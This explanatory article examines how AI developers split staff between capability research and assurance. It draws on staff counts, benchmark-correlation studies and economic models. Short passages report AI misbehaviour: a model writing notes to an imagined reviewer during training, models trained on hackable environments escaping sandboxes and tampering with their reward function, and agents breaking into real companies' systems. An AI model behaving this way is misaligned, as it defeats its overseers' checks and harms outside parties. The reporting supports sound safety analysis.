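# How AI developers divide staff between capability research and assurance

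## What counts as capability work, and what counts as assurance?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ people for two broad purposes. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more, such as by training them on more data, teaching them to write software or adding product features. Assurance is work meant to find out whether a system is safe, secure and reliable, and to keep it so. Testers, security engineers and the people who watch for misuse all do assurance, and they usually work in several departments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety goals, warns that many of the goals require coordination across reporting lines.

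Developers can't use the same engineers, chips and time for capability research and assurance at once, unless a single piece of work serves both. Much of the work does serve both, which makes the division hard to measure.

### From training to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. The stages overlap, and developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

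In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers design the model and choose the data. Data teams filter out duplicates and harmful material, sometimes including dangerous knowledge. Infrastructure engineers keep the chips working together, and security engineers protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

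Post-training turns this raw model into something useful, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task with an automatic scoring rule is called a training environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes in unusual detail who does what at this stage. Environment owners build the tasks, and quality and monitoring teams check them. These teams use automated reviews before and during training runs, and a person rules on each problem the reviews flag. They look mainly for reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing the assigned task. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

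Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or failures, before and after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evaluation of Astra, a model the company readied for release in September 2026. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about turning known software flaws into working attacks. Evaluators worried that those flaws had appeared in its training data, so they assembled 20 more recent ones. Astra did well on these too, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks.

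Testing of this kind can miss severe misalignment. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on deployment. For Astra, the layers of protection were refusals trained into the model, classifiers (automatic detectors) around it, and later analysis of usage to find abusers. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reserved the most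 advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. While safeguards staff do this work, product engineers build the interface and tools around the model, and deployment engineers prepare the servers.

Once the model is in use, monitors check its reasoning and actions and can halt a task, and response staff investigate new jailbreaks at any hour. User feedback and incident reports go to the people who train the next update. Building, checking and operating overlap most at this stage, because one change to the serving software may add a feature, fix a fault and alter what the monitors can detect.

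Five terms recur in accounts of this work. The tasks in the table follow practices described by Anthropic, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and in the Astra account.

| Term | Meaning | A typical day's task |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testing a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or failures | Confirm that a hacking challenge has a solution and that the test machine has no internet access, then run the model on it |
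| Security | Protecting models, data and company systems from theft, sabotage and intrusion | Remove an account's permanent access to systems that hold model weights |
| Safeguards | Filters, classifiers, account checks and usage rules that prevent misuse of a deployed model | Try every known jailbreak against a new version of a classifier |
| Deployment infrastructure | The systems that serve, isolate, log and update models in use | Move a service into a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and check that its logs still arrive |
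| Training environment | A task with an automatic scoring rule, for reinforcement learning | Rewrite a scoring rule that a model can satisfy without doing the task |

### Where the border blurs

The definitions sort work by its purpose, but one activity can have two purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers reward the answers that people prefer. People prefer a model that declines to help a poisoner, and they also want it to answer correctly, write clearly and finish the job. The same round of training therefore makes the model both safer and easier to sell, and no accounting rule can divide the hours between those purposes.

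Work on training environments can also be both capability work and assurance. Teams build these environments mostly to teach skills, but a badly built one can teach unwanted behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function, far more than Anthropic's released models did. Anthropic does not claim that faulty environments are the only source of such behaviour, but on this evidence, an engineer who repairs a faulty scoring rule both improves how the environment teaches skills and removes a hazard.

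Reliability engineers, who keep services running under load, are even harder to classify because both paying customers and safeguards depend on their work. A classifier can't block anything if it times out, and a monitor needs logs to examine. Companies draw the line differently. When Anthropic announced a safeguards research team in 2025, it described the wider Safeguards organisation as responsible for building deployment infrastructure as well as for safety mechanisms and user policies.

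These definitions affect the assurance share, which is assurance staff divided by all staff under a stated definition of both. For example, a company of 1,000 people might have 60 in teams named for safety or security and another 140 working on reliability, deployment infrastructure and the checking of training environments. Its assurance share would be 20% if those 140 count as assurance and 6% if they don't. Anyone comparing published head counts first has to decide how to classify such staff.

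### Can measurement settle it?

The results of a piece of work may be easier to observe than its purpose. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks promoted as safety tests measure anything apart from general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers first put the scores of many models on a dozen capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with one row per model, and standardised each column. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the direction along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is its position along that direction, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they arranged the scores on each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and computed the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark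 and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
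| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not merely repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The MT-Bench figure is directly relevant to preference training because, by this measure, being preferred is nearly the same as being capable.

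A correlation across models of very different sizes cannot show whether a particular team's work made a particular model safer, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. They also point out that people tend to label research as safety work because a safety team published it, which anyone counting staff should remember.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of those for the main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) measured something separate, and models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. BBQ's accuracy score,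 often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement among safety tests may reflect how many different things "safety" covers, and doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are poor.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are safe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets a headline score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. When Wang and colleagues scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the results correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the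 correlation fell to 0.16. The study is exploratory and ran each model once per benchmark, but the scoring flaw does not depend on the sample because it comes from how the score is calculated.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. This fits a tentative earlier observation by Ren and colleagues that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability while scores on tests of behavioural tendency did not. The two kinds of test can give different results because a model can know what it ought to do without doing it.

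So benchmark results cannot show which of a company's staff do capability work and which do assurance, though they can expose some doubtful claims. Whatever it is called, a team whose achievements consist of better TruthfulQA scores has shown little that a larger training run would not have delivered.

### What there is to divide

A company can divide four things between capability work and assurance: staff, computing power, training time, and the authority to stop a release. The division of staff is the most visible.

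Management can reassign staff quickly. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. A head count taken in May would therefore have differed from one taken in February. Each team had criteria to meet before returning.

Much checking is now automatic, so a head count leaves out the computing power used for assurance. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models in training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads.

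Training time is the schedule of the training runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had frozen changes to its production training environments for about a month that April. A company can make such a pause without hiring anyone, but the pause may cost more than a small team's salaries for a year.

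Findings have consequences only if there is authority to act on them. That authority can come from a written rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. Authority can also belong to particular people, but reporting lines do not necessarily show who has it. Evaluators who report to the product's manager may have a veto that evaluators in a separate department lack.

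A hypothetical example shows how much evaluators' authority can matter. Two companies each have a model with 20 serious faults. The first company's 60 evaluators find 18 of them, but the product manager decides which to fix and, with the launch date close, fixes five, so the model ships with 15 faults. The second company's ten evaluators find only nine, but they can hold the release until engineers have fixed all nine, so that model ships with 11 faults.

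The number of faults removed is the number found multiplied by the share that someone acts on. The larger team would remove as many faults as the smaller one if its manager fixed half of what it found. The smaller team would lose its advantage if it searched poorly and found only three faults, because its veto would then remove only three. Evaluators with a veto will also sometimes hold back a model over a false alarm, which this calculation does not include.

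Real companies face the same problem in deciding what to do with a doubtful warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Adding more monitors would not have helped, because the flags were already correct. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI instead puts the burden on staff to show that the alert is false. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they cannot show this within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

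## How many people do assurance work at the leading AI developers?

In early 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, for figures on their safety staff, but none provided any. Outsiders therefore have to estimate from online profiles, team pages, job advertisements and published research. The broadest of these estimates put the number at 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. That percentage depends on the method used, and other defensible assumptions can triple it.

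### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, made the estimate for Olson's March 2026 column. Its software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic and 254 at the other three companies combined.

The definition was wide, covering work on aligning AI with human values, keeping AI tools secure and protecting users from psychological harm. Glass.ai also looked for relevant people among those with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", and it included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). Bug bounty participants are usually not employees, so the 373 may include people who do not belong in the 11,000. But a crawl misses people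 whose public profiles are vague or missing, and those who guard model weights have some reason to keep their profiles vague. Olson acknowledges that the count probably misses some relevant staff at each company.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not answer.

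Anthropic's objection could well be right. Suppose one company employs 100 full-time evaluators, while another employs none but has 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of the week testing what they build. Both devote the working time of 100 full-time employees, or 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), to testing. A crawl for full-time safety staff would count 100 people at the first company and none at the second. But a company whose engineers did no testing could make the same objection, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart without time records.

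Olson takes the companies' silence as a hint that safety may not be the priority they claim. This inference is weak because, as she also reports, the same companies typically refuse to describe how they develop their models or what data they train on. Still, they have payroll records and could easily correct the estimate, so their statement that it is too low deserves less weight than a figure would.

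### A narrower count of researchers

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gave much smaller numbers. He estimated the size of the technical AI safety research field one organisation at a time, and put Anthropic at 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. Together they make up about 14% of his total of roughly 600. He put the UK government's AI Security Institute at 50, more than any of the companies. His separate list of non-technical staff, who work on subjects such as governance and policy, adds ten people each at OpenAI and DeepMind.

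McAleese checked LinkedIn and each organisation's team page and research output, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". At the companies, he counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This excludes most security engineers, abuse investigators and people who maintain classifiers. He acknowledges that it also excludes staff who work on safety some of the time, who could add considerably to the total.

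Several readers thought the numbers too low. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years since his 2022 count. His figure for 2016, for example, had gone from fewer than 50 researchers in the field to more than 100. This reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people he had missed, the current total was probably 50% to 100% too low as well.

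McAleese had also changed his model, which weakens that argument. The old model assumed that an organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The new one assigns the present size to every year since the founding, so a group of ten founded in 2015 counts as ten people from the start. This change alone raises the estimates for the early years, but it doesn't affect the one for 2025. Better evidence of an undercount is that the 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and McAleese then counted 604.

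Even with the full correction, the three companies would have had about 130 to 170 technical safety researchers, less than half of Glass.ai's 373. Some of the difference is xAI, which McAleese did not list. The comparison is cleaner for Anthropic alone, where McAleese's figure was 40 people in 2025 and Glass.ai's was 119 in March 2026. Anthropic was hiring fast in between, and Glass.ai counted more kinds of work, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase was actual growth in staff.

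### How large is the whole company?

Calculating the share of a developer's staff who do assurance work also requires its total head count. Anthropic disclosed its total in the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that, according to the filing, the company's workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also gives a head count of about 5,300.

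Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, between those two dates, so the company's total workforce at the time has to be estimated. Using September's 5,300 employees would give a share of 2.2%, which is too low because the company was smaller in March. If Anthropic grew by the same percentage every month, it had about 3,200 employees at the end of March, and safety staff were 3.7% of them. If it added the same number of people every month, it had about 4,050, and the share was 2.9%. Both estimates are close to the 3.4% for the four companies together. On these figures, the developer best known for its concern with safety did not have an unusually large share of safety staff, unless Glass.ai missed more people there than elsewhere. Anthropic's description of its own organisation gives some reason to think Glass.ai did miss more people there.

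Because Anthropic grew so fast, it had to multiply its assurance staff by 5.6 between the end of 2024 and September 2026 to keep the share of its staff doing assurance work constant. If it had only tripled them, that share would have fallen by almost half.

The share can also rise quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company. Adding them would bring the total to about 270, but whether they belong in it depends on how safety work is defined. Glass.ai's description covers security but doesn't mention reliability or privacy.

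### What job advertisements add

Job postings show where a company wants to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", meaning sales and related work. Much of that category's growth came from technical staff who help customers use AI.

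| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, all roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Technical help for customers | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of the jobs it listed, which implies roughly 700 openings in total. On that basis, about 200 were go-to-market roles and about 50 were research roles.

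The analysis gives no separate figure for safety or security, so it can't be used to calculate the share of openings that are for assurance work. The number of openings also doesn't translate directly into the number of staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may already be large or may not exist yet. Some listings also fall between capability work and assurance, such as those for Anthropic's Environment Scaling team, which builds training environments and manages the vendors who supply them.

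The number of sales staff affects the share of employees who do assurance work. If a company with 120 assurance staff among 3,000 employees hires 1,000 salespeople, the share falls from 4% to 3%, although nobody has moved from testing to capability research. The total should exclude sales staff when the question is how a company divides its technical effort, but include them when it is about the priorities of the whole business, since the money spent on them could have paid for testers.

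Comparisons between companies have the same problem. DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. DeepMind's total therefore omits the sales staff that OpenAI and Anthropic employ in large numbers, which makes its assurance share look higher than theirs would on the same basis. Google's security staff may also protect DeepMind's models without being on DeepMind's payroll, which would make the share look lower.

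### How far can the share move?

The calculation can be written as

assurance share = (A + m) / (T − x),

where A is the number of assurance staff found, m the number missed, T the total workforce and x the staff left out of the comparison, such as salespeople. The table starts from Glass.ai's figures and changes one or two of these quantities at a time.

| Assumption | Assurance staff | Workforce | Share |
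|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's figures unchanged | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Sales staff are 20% of the workforce and left out | 373 | 8,800 | 4.2% |
| Sales staff are 30% of the workforce and left out | 373 | 7,700 | 4.8% |
| Glass.ai missed 300 security staff | 673 | 11,000 | 6.1% |
| The true number is three times as high | 1,119 | 11,000 | 10.2% |
| The true number is three times as high, and sales staff (30%) are left out | 1,119 | 7,700 | 14.5% |

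Only the first row uses reported figures, and the other rows are illustrations. The 30% for sales staff is close to the go-to-market share of job openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is probably too high for existing staff across all four companies, because sales hiring had only recently accelerated and DeepMind sells little.

The 300 security staff also need careful counting, because Glass.ai already searched for people who keep AI tools secure. Adding a company's entire security department would count some of them twice. The row should cover only people the crawl missed, perhaps including engineers who protect internal networks and would not describe their work as AI safety.

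Excluding 30% of the workforce from the total multiplies the assurance share by about 1.4, however many assurance staff there are. Changing the definition of assurance can have a much larger effect. For the share to reach 10% of the whole workforce, Glass.ai must have missed about 730 people, or two out of every three who do assurance work. For 20%, it must have missed more than 1,800, or five out of six. Its crawler is unlikely to have missed that many people with "safety" in their job descriptions, but it could easily have missed that many reliability engineers, deployment engineers and people who check training environments, because its search didn't cover those roles.

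At the other extreme, McAleese's 85 researchers would be 0.8% of the same 11,000, though this comparison is rough because his figures are from 2025 and exclude xAI. A critic who counts only safety researchers and a company that counts everyone who keeps its systems safe and running could therefore publish shares more than ten times apart without either misreporting anything.

### Publications as a substitute for staff

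Publications are easier to count than staff. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index of publications. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023. He gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which assigned probabilities to safety, capabilities and other. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety publications changed over time.

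OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling in what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was mostly a product of 2023. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while its product teams began to publish more.

When Finke reposted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum, readers pointed out that he had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of the company's safety posts appear. He agreed that he would probably have to produce a second version. Until someone repeats the analysis with the missing posts, the decline in the Anthropic result is not good evidence that the company shifted its effort away from safety.

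A second objection, which applies to all three companies, is that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model but are freer to publish safety work. A company with 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects might publish eight of the former and 12 of the latter. Safety would then make up 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. Finke asked whether successful capability results would come out anyway after about six months, and the reader who had raised the objection answered that they rarely do. DeepMind's publications also have a bias in the other direction, because they include a good deal of scientific research unrelated to large language models, which lowers the share devoted to safety.

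Finke describes the analysis as accurate but doubts how well it measures what he wanted to know. He notes that a paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page, and suggests weighting each publication by its number of authors. That would bring the measure closer to staff time but would still miss unpublished work.

### Asking the companies

A survey avoids guesswork if companies answer it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sends developers a questionnaire to help grade their safety practices. The questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had nine questions in the section "Safety Practices, Frameworks, and Teams", 16 in a section on whistleblowing policies, and six in a section on external testing before release.

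Five of the nine companies completed the voluntary survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. xAI had also left Olson's questions unanswered, so outsiders have less information about it than about the other three companies in the Glass.ai count. The index's seven reviewers grade companies largely on public policies, research and disclosures, and use the survey as a supplement. A good grade therefore mainly reflects what a company has published, and is not evidence that it employs many people to carry out its policies.

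### What no outside count can show

Even an exact list of names and job titles would not show how people spend their time. An engineer whose title is "member of technical staff" may build a product feature and test a safeguard on the same day. Only the company can find out how its staff divide their time, and it may never have collected that information.

Staff lists leave out automated checking, which is growing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) that, according to an amended version of Anthropic's filing, Claude increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits, as well as running experiments and writing code. In April 2026 the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly personnel expenses, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. By September the value was more than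 250 times its January level. Customer prices differ from costs, and the figure covers every department. But if much of the testing and research now runs on computing power, the division of staff may differ widely from the division of work. The division of computing power would then be a relevant measure, and OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of its computing power to safety research.

The size of a team also doesn't measure what it achieves. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen of DeepMind's approximately 4,000 staff did most of its research on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the primary author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. She sees these as signs of how little the companies invest in work they like to publicise. They are equally good evidence that a very small team can do important work when the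 task is to solve a research problem or write a document.

Much other assurance work has to go on all the time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for illness and holidays. A company that needs one specialist on duty at all times for each of its classifiers, monitors and security alerts has to find at least 13 people. Whether 119 people are enough therefore depends on which tasks they cover. A crawl of staff profiles could count 119 people both at a company with every post filled and at one with nobody to answer a security alert at night.

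## Why might a company hire too few assurance staff, or too many?

A company may leave a night post unfilled by oversight, or deliberately because it expects an unanswered alert to cost it less than the extra salaries. Even if the company is right about the cost, the decision can be bad for other people, who may suffer most of the harm when the alert turns out to be real.

### Harm that falls on other people

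Suppose a company has N employees and assigns c of them to capability work and a to assurance, so that c + a = N. The first few people on a team usually achieve more than the last few. A logarithm represents this simply, because every doubling of the team then adds the same amount. The company chooses c and a to maximise

v ln(c) + s k ln(a),

where v weights the gain from capability work, k weights the harm that assurance prevents, and s is the share of that harm the company would bear.

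One more person on capability work adds about v/c, and one more on assurance adds about sk/a. If these amounts differ, the company can do better by moving someone, so at the best division they are equal. That gives a/c = sk/v and, because c = N − a,

a/N = sk/(v + sk).

Let v = 9 and k = 3. A company that would bear all the harm (s = 1) puts 3/12 of its staff, or 25%, into assurance. If it would bear only a third of the harm (s = 1/3), it puts in 1/10, or 10%. The share falls even if nobody is careless or misjudges the danger. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the right share for any company.

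The fall from 25% to 10% comes entirely from s, which depends on the kind of harm. Customers who can't use a service may stop paying for it, so the company bears much of the cost of an outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, much of the harm falls on the person depicted. Bankruptcy also limits s, since a company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

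Differences in how much of each harm the company bears distort the mix of assurance work as well as the total. Suppose that outages and misuse that harms strangers are equally harmful, with k = 1.5 for each, and that the company bears all the harm from outages but a tenth of the harm from misuse. It will put 14.1% of its staff on outages and 1.4% on misuse. If it counted everyone's losses, it would put 12.5% on each. It therefore has slightly too many people preventing outages and far too few preventing misuse, an imbalance that can't be seen from its overall assurance share.

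The 25% benchmark assumes that the company's gain from capability work equals the gain to everyone. The table relaxes this assumption, then adds revenue from assurance. In every row, v = 9 for the company and k = 3.

| Assumption | Company's choice | Best share counting everyone's gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| The company bears all the harm | 25% | 25% |
| It bears a third of the harm | 10% | 25% |
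| It bears a third, and keeps only a third of the benefit of its capability work | 10% | 10% |
| It bears a third, and half its gain from capability work is business taken from rivals | 10% | 40% |
| It bears a third, and assurance also earns revenue, with a weight of 2 | 25% | 36% |

In the third row, users get benefits from better models that they don't pay for, so the full gain from capability work is 27 instead of 9. The company then undervalues both kinds of work by the same proportion, and its choice of 10% is right. In this model, a company that escapes some of the harm it causes understaffs assurance only if the share of the harm it bears is smaller than the share of the benefits it keeps.

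### Work that is hard to measure

A company that has decided to spend a quarter of its effort on assurance still has to get its employees to do the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how pay affects an employee who has several tasks. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics expect them to spend more time on the basic skills that tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

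At a hypothetical company, an engineer puts effort t₁ into shipping features and t₂ into looking for faults. The employer benefits from both but can measure only the features, and those with some error. It pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Effort has a personal cost to the engineer, C(t₁, t₂), but some work is enjoyable, so the engineer will do a certain amount without a bonus.

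The engineer works on features until the burden of a little more effort equals the bonus rate, α. Looking for faults earns no bonus, so the engineer does it only until a little more would become a burden. If the employer raises the bonus, effort on faults changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂ for each extra unit of effort on features. C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the burden of a little more work on the other. C₂₂, which is positive, is how quickly looking for faults becomes more burdensome as the engineer does more of it.

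The effect of the bonus therefore depends on the sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks compete for the engineer's time and attention, and the bonus draws effort away from finding faults. If it is negative, one task makes the other easier, and the bonus increases effort on both. For example, an engineer who has to understand a piece of code thoroughly to extend it may notice more of its faults.

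Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, C₁₁ is how quickly work on features becomes more burdensome, r is the employee's aversion to risk and σ² is the measurement error. The top line is the value of the extra features minus the value of the fault-finding they displace. Let B₁ = 4 and B₂ = 6, and suppose the measurement is perfect, so that the bottom line is 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is 4. If each extra hour on features displaces half an hour of fault-finding, it is only 1. If it displaces a full hour, the result is −2, so any bonus for features would do harm.

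One remedy is therefore to weaken the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when each hour spent on one task is taken from the other and the result is worthless without the unmeasured task. Another is to separate the jobs. In their model, when one of two employees is to put in more total effort, the employer does best to give that person the tasks that are easiest to monitor, with strong bonuses, and the other the tasks that are hardest to monitor. The first employee can then no longer earn more by neglecting the hard-to-monitor tasks.

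This part of the model leaves out any advantage of having one person do both tasks. The person who builds a training environment may be best able to see how a model could exploit it, and separating the jobs would lose some of that knowledge. With separate jobs, a manager must also decide how many people do each. If that manager earns a bonus for releasing models on time, they face the engineer's problem on a larger scale and may cut the fault-finding jobs.

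The argument depends on assurance being harder to measure than capability work. That is plausible for preventing rare disasters, because a year without a breach may be due to good security or to luck. It is less plausible for jailbreak tests, which produce a score every time someone runs them.

### One weak step

The allocation formula treats all assurance as a single pool in which any person can make up for any other. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production that doesn't work this way. He took the name from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other parts had worked. Leaving capital aside, his expected output is

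n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where n is the number of tasks, B is the output per worker if everything goes perfectly, and each q is the proportion of the product's value that survives the worker's performance of that task.

With ten tasks at q = 0.99, the product keeps 90% of its value on average. If one task falls to 0.5, the product keeps only 46%. Raising that task from 0.5 to 0.6 increases output by a fifth, while making one of the other nine perfect increases it by 1%. For an AI developer, excellent evaluation may therefore be worth little if thieves can copy the model's weights.

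Because the quality of each task is multiplied together, capability and assurance also increase each other's value. An assurance mistake wastes more when the AI model is valuable. In Kremer's model, the firm with the most skilled workers in its other tasks will pay the most for a skilled worker in the remaining one. When tasks come in sequence, the most skilled people work at the final stages, where a mistake destroys the most accumulated work. By this reasoning, a developer that has just spent months on a training run should want some of its best people checking the release.

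The O-ring model therefore gives a company a self-interested reason to take assurance seriously. It predicts underinvestment only if the company misjudges which step is weak, or if a failure would hurt outsiders without reducing the product's value to the company.

Kremer's model doesn't imply that a company should hire more people either. He assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, and his n is the number of tasks, not people. Hiring ten more evaluators would not help a company whose weak step is protecting its model weights.

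He also assumes that mistakes are independent and that each one reduces the value of the whole product. Safeguards often work differently, because one layer can catch what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. With two layers, one in 100 does, which is worse but not ruinous. A fourth layer would stop only nine more attacks in every 10,000. Layers add less protection if they share a flaw, for instance if the same jailbreak gets past both the model's refusals and the classifier. A layer also protects only the route it guards, and a thief needs just one unguarded route. Both descriptions can therefore fit the same company, which may have more layers than it needs against jailbreaks and nobody checking a contractor's access.

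### Competition between developers

A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an early formal version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A number e, between 0 and 1, measures how much each team would mind another team's success.

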